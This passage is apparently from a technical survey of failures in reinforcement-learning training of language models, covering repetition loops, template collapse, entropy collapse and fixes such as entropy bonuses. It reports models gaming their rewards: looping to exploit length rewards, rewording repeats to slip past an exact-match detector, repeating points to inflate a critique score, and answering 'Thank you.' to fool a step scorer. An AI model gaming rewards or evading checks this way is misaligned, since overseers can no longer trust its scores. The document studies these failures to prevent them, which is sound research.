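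The advantage has limits. At λ = 0.00009, roughly the largest value at which the exact optimum still favours sensible text, the looping policy gives up only 0.09. The bonus also rewards any kind of uncertainty, so it does not rule out the repeated sentence templates that Du and Tanaka-Ishii saw.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) includes a lemma about training without answer keys, in which a model earns reward by agreeing with the majority of its own samples and might learn to give the same answer every time. According to the lemma, if a policy enforces agreement by collapsing its reasoning, its KL divergence from the reference grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that a constant share of positions each deviate from the reference by at least a fixed amount. The lemma is compatible with loops that add little KL divergence, because that amount can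 be small. A strong loop can satisfy the assumption with only 0.001 nats per token, which adds up to one nat over 1,000 tokens.

Loops can lower the average KL per token in a training log while making the answer much worse. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens with an average divergence of 0.05 nats, followed by a loop of 5,000 tokens with an average of 0.001. The average over the whole output falls from 0.05 to about 0.005.

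All these penalties are calculated from assumed probabilities. To test them, researchers could take looping outputs from a reward-trained model, have the reference model score every token, and compare the penalty for the first few copies with that for later ones. They could then train with rewards that either favour or punish loops and check whether the frequency of loops changes as the formula predicts. If the reference model gave the looping tokens a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.999, the KL penalty for 1,000 tokens would be 693 nats, making it a strong defence against loops after all.

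## Training runs that ended in repetition or fixed templates

In theory, loops should spread during reward training if they score even slightly better than other outputs, because the KL penalty on them is so small. Few published training logs are detailed enough to check this. Whether the reward rises or falls as loops spread can help identify the cause. Very small steps along the exact policy gradient can't lower the expected reward, so if loops spread because they earn more reward, the score should rise. A falling score suggests another cause, such as sampling noise, updates that are too large, or a pattern that carries over from a few answers to all the others.

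### A collapse within five updates

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on about 8,000 mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. A process reward model, which they had trained on human judgements of individual reasoning steps, scored every step of each solution. For a tenth of the problems, a program also compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Each update used eight answers to each of 64 problems, with each answer limited to 8,192 tokens, and a KL penalty of strength 0.001. This combination of rewards produced the team's best models, but the run that collapsed used doubled process rewards.

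They tracked the share of answers that hit the length limit and the share that were highly repetitive, separately for right and wrong answers. Up to step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training continued normally. At step 361, both shares rose above zero for right answers for the first time. By step 365, rewards and test accuracy had dropped sharply. Length and repetition kept rising in both right and wrong answers until about step 380. Each training step made one update, so the collapse took about five updates.

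Cheng and colleagues conclude that long, repetitive answers marked as correct caused the collapse. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Training makes a loop in a wrong answer less likely, because such an answer usually scores below average, but makes a loop in an answer marked correct more likely. Timing alone can't establish the cause, though. If the model had started to loop more for some other reason, some of those loops would have come after a correct final answer, and the log would look the same.

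The batch size is another reason for doubt. Only about 51 of the 512 answers in each update came from problems with a reference answer, so the program could have rewarded at most about 250 answers over the five updates, and only some of those contained loops. The process reward model was the only scorer on the other 90% of problems. Its training data contained no endless repetition, so its scores for such text may have been uninformative, and they counted double in this run.

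The falling reward suggests that, on average, looping answers did not receive more reward than the answers they replaced. The checking program gives a right answer the same reward whether it stops or continues into a loop. Looping may have spread because the same weights produce every answer. It is much the same on every problem, so updates that favour it on a few problems can add up, whereas the reasoning that solves one problem may help less with the next.

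The model also had little to learn, which may explain the speed. Once the context contains a few copies of a sentence, self-reinforcement keeps the loop going, so training only has to make a loop more likely to start or slightly raise a token probability that is already high.

Recovery would be harder than collapse. If every answer to a problem loops until the length limit and the program marks them all wrong, its marks give the model no signal to stop looping. The process scores might still differ between answers, so recovery may still be possible.

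### Why zero reward for detected loops did not help

Cheng and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by giving repetitive correct answers a reward of 0 instead of 1. To detect repetition, they compared every pair of positions in a text and measured how far the text after one matched the text after the other. They treated an answer as highly repetitive if the resulting score was above 0.2.

In the eight words "so x is 5 so x is 5", for example, four words match starting from the two occurrences of "so", three from "x", two from "is" and one from "5", for a total of ten. If the second half is reworded as "thus x equals 5", which means the same thing, only "x" and "5" match, and the total falls to two.

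The run still collapsed. Cheng and colleagues report that the model learned to repeat itself with near-synonyms, which the score does not detect. A partial check can encourage this by raising the advantage of the repetition it misses. In their method, the program's part of an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other answers in the group. Suppose four of eight answers are marked correct, two with exact loops and two with reworded loops. Each of the four has an advantage of 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57. If the exact loops now get zero, the advantage of each reworded loop rises to 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86.

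The change may also have failed because it affected only the program's reward, which applied to a tenth of the problems, and left the process rewards as they were. The switch to near-synonyms suggests that the program's reward did influence the model, but it doesn't show that this reward started the collapse.

### Rewards for length

The evidence that training rewarded loops is much clearer in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, where Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta. They first taught it to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning, then trained it on mathematics problems with a reward that depended on both correctness and length. They wanted the model to keep correct answers short and to think longer when it was likely to be wrong.

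The reward depended on s = ½(1 + cos(πL/L_max)), which falls from 1 to 0 as the answer's length L grows from 0 to the limit L_max of 14,336 tokens. A correct answer received 1 + s, a wrong answer received −10s, and any answer that hit the limit received −10.

| Length (tokens) | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
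| Just under the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| At the limit | −10 | −10 |

If an answer is right with probability p, its expected reward below the limit is

p(1 + s) − 10s(1 − p) = p + s(11p − 10).

Extra length lowers s, so it raises the expected reward whenever p is below 10/11 (about 91%), even if the extra text doesn't improve accuracy. On a hard question, lengthening a wrong answer from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens raises the reward by 7.1, while correcting it at the longer length adds only another 2.6.

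With enough training, the model lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. They observed stronger pressure towards length, and more repetition with it, when training accuracy was low, as the formula predicts.

The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, could do little about this. If the reference model gives each token of an established loop a probability of 0.999, another 7,168 tokens of looping add about 7.2 nats to the KL term. That lowers the reward by 0.07, a hundredth of the gain.

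Yeo and colleagues then added a repetition penalty. Their algorithm records every 40-token sequence in an answer, and if a sequence has occurred before, each token in the new copy receives −0.05. A ten-token sentence has to appear five times in a row before the penalty applies, but in a loop of several thousand tokens the total penalty far exceeds any reward the model could gain from length. The penalty made answers shorter and improved results on other tests.

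This penalty also relies on exact matches, so changing one word in every 40 tokens would avoid it. It may have worked where the zero reward failed because it targets the tokens at fault. Yeo and colleagues found that it worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than as a single deduction for the whole answer. Discounting the penalty by 1% per token also helped, because each token is then penalized mainly for repetition soon after it. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems was 57.8% with this discount and 55.7% without it. The loops also had a different source. Yeo and colleagues were cancelling a known incentive, whereas it is unclear what drove the loops in the other run.

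A reward for length can also harm training much sooner. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier proposal that adds an answer's length as a fraction of the maximum (L/L_max) to its reward for correctness. A wrong answer of maximum length then earns about as much as a very short correct one. By step 54, 52.9% of answers were hitting the limit, and accuracy suffered badly. Xin and colleagues report the length of these answers but not how much of the added text was repetition.

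Xin and colleagues' own reward does not check whether the answer is right. It rewards a valid mathematical format and a moderate length, with the highest reward at half the window and a deduction for answers that nearly fill it. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with this reward averaged 56.8 on three tests, compared with 53.0 for training on correctness. Some answers to complex problems kept switching between approaches and repeated phrases, but the run did not collapse. Xin and colleagues suspect the model was exploiting the length reward in those answers. The shape of the reward matters here because, once an answer reaches half the window, further repetition lowers its score.

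### Judges that overlook repetition

Other runs rewarded a quality that repetition could imitate. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. A correct choice earned 1, plus a bonus if the critique raised the same main points as a human critique. A second language model extracted the points and scored their similarity with F1, which combines the share of the model's points that match the human's and the share of the human's points that the model covers. The bonus required a score above 0.5.

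Late in training, the critiques became extremely long because the model kept repeating the same criticism. The bonus rose while the choices became less accurate. This could happen if the scorer counted every copy of a repeated point. Suppose a human raises two points, and the model matches one of them and adds three others that don't match. Half of the human's points and a quarter of the model's points are matched, so the F1 score is 0.33. If the model repeats the matching point five more times, six of its nine points match, and the F1 score rises to 0.57. The model earns the bonus without adding any new insight.

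The researchers had first scored the model only on how many of the human's points it covered, which led it to list far too many criticisms. After the later failure, they instructed the scorer to check for repeated arguments first. They give no figures for how well this worked.

Repetition rose more gently in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, where Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. In one version, a judge model scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The training score rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original, as scored by a separate judge, levelled off after a few hundred steps. Entropy fell by about 27%, a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and stray symbols appeared in some stories, but the output did not collapse into loops.

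Motwani and colleagues suggest that models exploit judges that are insensitive to repeated wording. Such a judge may prefer repetitive stories, or it may not notice the repetition, in which case the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. They did not test which is true, but their theory offers a way to do so. They show that the expected gain in quality from letting a judge pick the better of two answers is μν, where μ is the average difference in quality between the answers and ν is how much more often than chance the judge picks the better one, with more weight on larger differences. For pairs of stories that differ only in repetition, ν would be close to zero if the judge ignored repetition and negative if it preferred it.

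Their results show that omitting a KL penalty isn't enough to cause repetition. Their training objective has no such penalty by default, yet in a second version, which compared stories in pairs and introduced the criteria one at a time, the repetition measure fell to 7.5, well below the original model's. The reward therefore seems to matter more than the penalty. Adding a KL penalty to this version reduced the share of stories preferred to the original model's from 73.9% to 50.5%, but the authors do not report its effect on repetition.

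In *Manifold Percolation*, Tong (2025) trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on film reviews with a reward for sentiment. After 300 steps, the model earned a higher reward than a version with an added diversity term, but its text had degenerated. A caption mentions "Good good good", which would be an obvious way to raise a sentiment score. However, the only full sample is a hostile review that breaks off into "ARCHAR", repeated to the end. That string has no obvious sentiment, and Tong does not report the classifier's score for it. It is also unclear how much of the review the model wrote, because the sample from the other version uses almost the same words up to the point where the loop begins. The case shows that training on a sentiment score can end in a loop, but one sample can't establish that the loop produced the higher reward.

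### Stock phrases instead of loops

A flaw in the scorer can also lead to very short answers. When Cheng and colleagues trained models with the process reward model alone, without reference answers, the models eventually replied to mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This happened in every such experiment, around step 270 in the run they describe in most detail. The process reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell.

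The process reward model reads a solution from left to right and scores each step without access to later steps. "Thank you." contains no mistake, so it gets a high score, and the model can't detect that the solution ends there. Because the stock phrase scores better than an attempt to solve the problem, a policy that always produces it is an attractor, and more training would only strengthen it. Reference answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to reduce this kind of collapse.

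Another template came from how the step scores were combined. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, so adding steps can increase the reward. Five steps scoring 0.5 each give the first step a credit of 2.5, and ten such steps give it 5. Cheng and colleagues use the lowest score instead, which is 0.5 in both cases. With the sum, training collapsed at training step 25. The process reward model gave high scores to general planning and lower ones to flawed calculations, so the model learned to plan without solving. One printed answer lists seven steps, ending with an instruction to "combine results", but never works out a number.

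These collapses look very different from the one at step 361, even though they come from the same team and closely related rewards. The score rose as the models switched to "Thank you." but fell as the loops spread. Reference answers fixed the "Thank you." problem by lowering that phrase's score, but they could not fix the loops in the same way because a loop can follow a correct answer.

### Agents that act over several turns

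Agents can fall into fixed patterns even though they receive new information after each action. RAGEN, a 2025 study of language models trained on simple games and puzzles over several turns, found a recurring failure that it calls the Echo Trap. The agents' reasoning settles into a few patterns that were rewarded earlier. Different attempts then earn nearly equal rewards, and the size of the training updates spikes.

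An agent could have trouble leaving the Echo Trap because of the drop in reward variance, since groups with identical rewards produce no update. Progress then depends on the occasional attempt whose reward differs from the rest of its group, and each one has a large effect. If one attempt in a group of eight fails and the rest succeed, for example, GRPO gives the failure an advantage of −2.65 and each success 0.38. The trap need not involve a loop in the text, since an agent can write a fluent paragraph that is nearly the same on every attempt.

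Entropy would reveal that kind of narrowing but not the template collapse described in RAGEN-2, in which the reasoning still varies but no longer depends on the task. To detect it, a researcher can estimate the mutual information between input and reasoning, which equals

I(X;Z) = E[ ln p(z|x) − ln p̄(z) ],

where p(z|x) is the probability of reasoning z for its own prompt x, and p̄(z) is the average probability of the same reasoning over all prompts. The estimate comes from taking a piece of reasoning, swapping in other prompts from the batch and having the model score the same text again.

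Suppose there are four equally common prompts, and the model gives a piece of reasoning z a probability of 10⁻²⁰ given its own prompt. If z is practically impossible given the other three, its average probability p̄(z) is a quarter of 10⁻²⁰, and the two log probabilities differ by ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If z has the same probability given all four prompts, the difference is zero. In both cases, z contributes 46 nats to the entropy estimate.

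RAGEN-2 reports that mutual information tracks final performance much more closely than entropy, on tasks that include planning, mathematics and web navigation. Its explanation is that when attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the reward has little influence on the update, so the KL penalty and entropy bonus dominate. Neither term encourages the model to reason differently about different inputs. An entropy bonus can also hide the problem, because it favours random variation whether or not it is relevant. On this account, template collapse can spread without earning extra reward, because the reward no longer counteracts it.

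Mutual information can also miss repetition. If an agent fell into a loop that repeated words from its prompt, each prompt would lead to a different loop, so the mutual information would stay high. A monitor therefore needs a separate check for repetition within each output.

Repeated actions are harder to judge than repeated text. In the EvoTrainer project, one training branch of the software-engineering agent SWE-4B doubled its number of turns while its score rose. The extra turns might be useful tests and corrections, or redundant commands that didn't lower the score. A researcher could check whether the score falls when the agent is limited to its earlier number of turns, or count how often it repeats a command when nothing has changed since the last time. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a clearer failure, in which a search agent flooded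 its tools with calls when no part of the reward covered its behaviour.

### Which loops earned extra reward

The most direct way to find out why a loop spread is to change the reward and train again. The five runs where repetition within the text increased differ considerably in how far they allow this test.

| Run | Known advantage of repetition | Result of changing the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length reward (Yeo and colleagues) | Up to 10 points for lengthening a wrong answer | A repetition penalty shortened answers and improved results |
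| Critique bonus (Wang and colleagues) | A rising bonus while accuracy fell | The scorer now checks for repeats, with no figures on the effect |
| Sentiment reward (Tong) | A higher reward, but no score for the loop itself | Not tested separately |
| Fixed rubric (Motwani and colleagues) | Not measured | Repetition fell, but several parts of the reward changed at once |
| Collapse at step 361 (Cheng and colleagues) | None from the checker over a right answer that stops | Zero reward for detected loops did not prevent the collapse |

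Only the length-reward run establishes that the reward caused the repetition. The incentive follows from the reward formula, the repetition appeared on the hard questions where that incentive was strongest, and a penalty on repetition reduced it. The evidence from the critique run is nearly as strong, since the bonus and the accuracy moved in opposite directions.

No run yet proves that loops can spread without any extra reward. The collapse at step 361 is the best candidate, because rewards fell as the loops took over, but the process reward model may have given the first loops extra reward before the average dropped. In an earlier experiment, Yeo and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and nothing for length, yet both models' answers grew until many hit the length limit and accuracy fell. They do not report whether the added text was repetitive, so this experiment is also inconclusive.

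Investigating the collapse at step 361 would take fairly little compute, because Cheng and colleagues saved their models every 50 steps and a researcher could restart the run from step 350, shortly before the trouble began. One copy could continue without process rewards, and another could give no reward of either kind to answers that hit the length limit, however they are worded. If only the copy without process rewards avoided the collapse, the process reward model would be the likely cause. If loops still spread in the second copy, something other than the reward for answers at the limit would have to be causing them. Each version would need several random seeds, because a collapse that takes five updates may depend on a few unlucky samples.

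## Measurements of entropy during reasoning training

Most reasoning runs don't break down as badly as the ones above. The model gets better at its task while its policy entropy falls, and researchers disagree about whether the fall is necessary for the improvement, a side effect of it, or a separate problem. A similar disagreement arose earlier over machine translation.

### Sharpening in machine translation

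In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) suspected that reward training helped mainly by making a model more confident in what it already preferred. They rewarded a German–English system for its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73, while the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. When they instead gave every translation the same reward of 1, BLEU still rose to 30.72.

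A constant reward contains no information, and the expected policy-gradient update is zero, but most individual updates favour common tokens. Suppose one token has a 90% probability, another has 10%, and the step size is 0.1. Nine times out of ten, the policy draws the common token and the gap between the two logits widens by 0.02. When it draws the rare token, the gap narrows by 0.18. These changes cancel on average, but a short run may contain few rare draws. When Choshen and colleagues took a single step from each of 10,000 pretrained distributions, the top tokens gained probability far more often than they lost it.

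Their simulations with an informative reward also showed the slow escape that bandit theory predicts. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right token was outside its top three about half the time.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied with a wider set of experiments. When they adapted a model to a different kind of text, ordinary policy gradient raised BLEU from 19.7 to 22.3, and subtracting the average reward raised it to 24.3. A constant reward sharpened the model more than any informative reward did, increasing the average probability of the top token by 115%, but it didn't improve the translations. On text the model already knew, sampling at a temperature of 1.2 during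 training reduced the sharpening from 25% to 17% and left BLEU almost unchanged.

Sharpening therefore can't explain the gains from adaptation. It may explain the small gain Choshen and colleagues saw, since their model had little left to learn from the reward. Both teams found that reward training sharpened the model, whether or not the sharpening helped.

### A curve that links entropy to accuracy

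Cui and colleagues measured the same tendency in reasoning models. They trained 11 base models, from four families and with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems without a KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

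They found that one formula fitted all the runs:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

In the formula R = b − a·exp(H), R is accuracy on validation problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. At zero entropy, exp(H) is 1, so accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.8, the formula gives an accuracy of 30.5% at 0.5 nats, 46.8% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. A run at 0.1 nats could therefore gain at most 3.2 percentage points from further training.

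To test the formula, Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. For final accuracy, the error was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding. The constants stayed about the same when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with three different algorithms, which suggests that a and b depend more on the model and data than on the algorithm.

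This relationship is useful, but to predict accuracy at a later step, a developer also needs to know the entropy at that step, because the formula depends on entropy rather than time. Calculating the ceiling doesn't require this, but the ceiling matters only if entropy actually runs out. The exponential shape is also hard to confirm over such a small range. In the example above, a straight line between the end points stays within about 1.2 points of the curve, a gap similar in size to the prediction errors.

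A good fit also does not show that the model gains accuracy by losing entropy. Two quantities that change quickly and then level off will lie close to a smooth curve even if neither affects the other. Part of the link may also be arithmetic. If wrong answers have higher entropy than right ones, average entropy falls as the share of right answers rises. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found that wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models they compared. When they restricted the comparison to questions with enough answers of both kinds, the difference remained clear in 10 of the 12.

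Suppose right answers average 0.2 nats of entropy per token and wrong ones 0.4. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.34 to 0.24 nats, even though the model is no more certain within either group. Entropy would fall in a straight line as accuracy rose. The shift toward right answers can't push entropy below 0.2 nats here, so it doesn't explain a fall to near zero, but it could account for part of the early drop.

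### Accuracy gains without lower entropy

A better test of the trade between entropy and accuracy is to keep entropy high and see whether accuracy still improves. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They used an entropy bonus that became stronger whenever entropy fell below its starting level of 0.37 nats. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level, while accuracy kept rising.

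The table compares this run with others from the same study. Accuracy is the average over 64 samples per question on five mathematics tests, and pass@64 is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 64.

| Training | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
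| Four updates, entropy kept near its starting level | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Four updates, only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Four updates, only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The last two runs reached almost the same accuracy, although their entropy differs by a factor of about 60. The run with the adjusted bonus more than doubled the original accuracy and lost little entropy, which shows that a model can improve without using up its entropy. This doesn't refute the curve, because Cui and colleagues fitted it only to runs without such intervention and say it may not be universal. The ceiling therefore describes one way of training and isn't a limit on what the model can learn.

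The relationship between entropy and accuracy also varies by task. For the Qwen model, which they trained only on mathematics, Jin and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.89 on coding problems and +0.63 on instruction following. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation on instruction following was −0.83. The Llama coefficients appear to come from only six data points, so the difference in sign between the models may mean little, but neither model's results support a general rule.

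Entropy doesn't always collapse, even without an entropy bonus. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes runs that started from a model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger one. With one update per batch, entropy didn't collapse in any run, whether 4, 8 or 16 answers were sampled per problem. More updates on the same batch made entropy fall faster and generally lowered test scores. But the lower scores may come from outdated data rather than low entropy, because later updates on a batch use answers from an older version of the policy.

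### Three tests of the covariance rule

According to the covariance rule, entropy falls when the logits of already probable tokens rise by more than those of improbable ones. This follows from calculus when the changes in the logits are small. Applying the rule to training also involves predicting those changes from the advantages, which requires plain gradient steps and a separate logit for every choice.

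Three teams tested the rule and reached apparently different results.

| | Cui and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with log-probability | Probability × advantage | Advantage, with and without the probability factor | Measured change in the logits |
| Unit | Whole answers | Sampled tokens | Every token in the vocabulary |
| Interval | One training step | One training step | From one saved checkpoint to the next |
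| Result | Curves with similar shapes | Weak rank correlations | Correct direction in 42 of 44 cases |

Yu and colleagues tested only the first step. Their measured logit changes already include everything the optimizer did, so they would probably have got a similar result with any optimizer if the changes were small enough. They also predicted the size of the changes with a median error of only 12.7%. This confirms that the approximation holds over fairly long stretches of training, but not that advantages caused the changes.

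Jin and colleagues also tested the second step and found weak correlations, which they attribute to the optimizer. The theory assumes plain gradient steps, but they trained with AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight and averages gradients over time. With AdamW's usual setting, the newest gradient contributes only a tenth of that average, so the entropy change at one training step depends heavily on earlier batches.

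Sampling noise is another likely cause. Cui and colleagues list the covariance contributions of individual tokens at the first step of a Qwen2.5-7B run. The average over all tokens is 0.003, but the top half averages 0.152, so the top half adds 0.076 to the overall average and the bottom half subtracts about 0.073. An error of 4% in either half could change the sign of the overall average. The top 0.02% of tokens average 5.65, so a few tokens have an outsized effect. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) reports the same pattern over 50 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

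Measurement noise matters more over short intervals. Suppose the true change in entropy varies by about 0.0005 nats from step to step, but measuring it on different problems adds an error of 0.007 nats. Even a perfect predictor of the true change would correlate at only 0.07 with the measured change. If the true changes between checkpoints vary by 0.1 nats, the same error hardly matters.

The three teams' results are therefore compatible. Logit changes predict entropy changes well, while the advantages in a single batch predict the next step poorly. It is less certain how well advantages predict entropy over longer periods.

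### When the sampler differs from the policy

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) studies training in which the model samples with a cutoff, such as top-p, but the update treats the tokens as samples from the full distribution. If every token gets the same positive advantage, the update shifts probability from the discarded tokens to the kept ones and entropy falls, while a uniform negative advantage raises entropy. Without a cutoff, a uniform advantage of either sign has no first-order effect on entropy on average.

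Advantages within a group add up to zero over answers, but not necessarily over tokens. Suppose four right answers have 500 tokens each and an advantage of 0.5, while four wrong ones have 1,500 tokens each and an advantage of −0.5. If every token counts equally, the average advantage is −0.25, which pushes entropy up under top-p sampling. In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues changed only how they treated answers that hit the length limit. Entropy rose when they counted these answers as failures and fell when they left them out of the update. Without a cutoff, the two kinds of run were indistinguishable.

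They trained with AdamW, and entropy's rate of change still followed their prediction across 13 versions of the training rule. Advantages can evidently still predict entropy under AdamW when a strong effect builds up over several steps. Jin and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, so the cutoff can't explain the weak correlations they found.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proposes a different correction, in which a positive average advantage raises entropy even without a cutoff. This can't hold in general, because the formula predicts a change in entropy even when every token has the same advantage and the samples come from the full distribution, in which case the expected update is zero.

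Entropy often falls steadily towards zero in reasoning training, but it can also rise suddenly. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes such jumps in agent training. It also derives a version of the covariance rule for whole answers, in which entropy rises if the less probable answers gain the most in log-probability.

### Low entropy without loops

A policy can have almost no entropy and still never repeat itself. If it has memorised one correct 500-token solution, every next token is certain, but each one moves the solution forward. A repetition loop requires the context to lead back to the same text. Low entropy doesn't start a loop, but it makes one harder to leave.

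The training results support this distinction. GTPO, one of the methods that Yu and colleagues tested, drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The final models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a 500-problem mathematics test under greedy decoding. Most of their outputs must therefore have reached an answer instead of looping until the length limit.

Another run in the same study failed in a way that loops could explain. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2%, answers grew to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all the answers in each group were then wrong, so the reward gave the model almost no signal for recovery. Rambling without repetition would produce the same figures, so they alone don't establish that the text repeated.

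Published entropy curves may also understate how often loops occur. Jin and colleagues first tried to train the Llama-3.1-8B base model, but it frequently produced endless repetition, which slowed the run and made it unstable. They switched to the instruction-tuned version, so their main comparisons leave out a model especially prone to loops.

Loops of repeated text can lower average entropy, just as they lower the average KL per token. An engineer who sees very low entropy therefore needs to check the text's length and repetition before deciding what caused it.

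### Variety that token entropy misses

Average token entropy is also a poor measure of variety between whole answers. The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of its token entropies, averaged over the answers the policy writes. A policy with 0.018 nats per token and answers of 1,000 tokens still has about 18 nats per answer, as much as an even choice among 66 million answers, though most of these might differ only in wording.

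A model can lose an entire method of solution with almost no change in its average entropy per token. If a policy is equally likely to solve a problem by algebra or geometry, that choice adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy of the answer. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, this is 0.0007 nats per token.

Token entropy is a better guide to variety in wording. In the Qwen runs, Jin and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in the answers. They also found that GRPO made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them, so lower entropy doesn't mean that the model's confidence has become a better indicator of correctness.

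Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy and measured their variety as the effective number of strategies, exp(H(Z)), where Z is the strategy. This number fell in every trained model they could assess, to between 84% and 99.9% of its original value. The two GTPO models, which had almost no token entropy, kept 84% and 86%.

Even these small losses could be close to complete collapse, because the effective number of strategies can't fall below 1. A model that originally used five strategies on average and retained 84% would still have 4.2, but one that started with 1.2 would have almost exactly one, which is complete collapse. The models that retained more strategies generally had higher pass@64, but that comparison includes only five or six trained models of each size, with one training run each.

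### Comparison with collapse under RLHF

Reasoning training seems to cause a different kind of collapse from RLHF, because a checking program gives all correct answers the same reward, whereas a reward model can score one of several equally good answers higher than the others. Some of the fall in entropy reflects real improvement, because the model makes fewer of the mistakes that come with high uncertainty.

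Severe entropy collapse is common in reasoning training, but models can learn to reason without it. Token entropy can fall almost to zero within a few hundred steps, and the models that Yu and colleagues assessed all lost some variety in their methods. But how far entropy falls depends strongly on the starting model, the number of updates per batch and the sampler. Jin and colleagues more than doubled accuracy while keeping most of the original entropy.

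## Trials of methods meant to prevent collapse

Jin and colleagues used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep entropy from collapsing. Other teams have changed the clipping rule, the weight of particular tokens or answers, the KL penalty or the reward itself. Nearly all of these methods raise token entropy, but few trials check whether the model also keeps more of its distinct answers.

### The plain entropy bonus

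An entropy bonus of strength λ changes the logit of each token a at a rate of

−λ π(a) [ln π(a) + H].

The rate is positive for any token with a probability below exp(−H), so the bonus raises the probability of unlikely tokens and lowers that of likely ones, whether or not the tokens make sense.

He and colleagues, who trained the Skywork reasoning models, first compared bonuses of λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.005. The larger one did more to prevent entropy collapse and gave better test scores. They later tried five strengths on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through one stage of reward training. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.01 and even 0.005, which had worked before, entropy eventually shot up and the model broke down, sooner with larger bonuses. The training data also mattered. With λ = 0.001 and otherwise identical settings, entropy fell steadily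 on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another.

Cui and colleagues got similar results with entropy bonuses. Bonuses of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A bonus of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model scored no better than the baselines.

He and colleagues suspect that the bonus causes instability because it covers the whole vocabulary and so raises the probability of many unintended tokens. A small amount of nonsense can make entropy look healthy. Suppose that one token is right at every position and 150,000 others are wrong and equally likely. If the wrong tokens share just 1.15% of the probability, entropy is already 0.2 nats. A 1,000-token answer would then contain about a dozen random tokens, any of which could derail the text that follows. A policy that produced no nonsense but chose evenly between two sensible tokens at 29% of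 positions would have the same average entropy, so the entropy curve could not distinguish the two.

No constant strength was reliable, so He and colleagues made the bonus adaptive. Its strength rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below a target of 0.2 nats and falls by 0.005 after each step with entropy above the target. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target. In a run with four updates per batch, this rule prevented collapse and improved test scores, but entropy remained unstable. They recommend the rule only for training with one or two updates per batch.

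### How clipping lowers entropy

Part of the fall in entropy comes from a safety device. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and GRPO limit how far one batch of answers can move the policy. For each token, they compute ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A).

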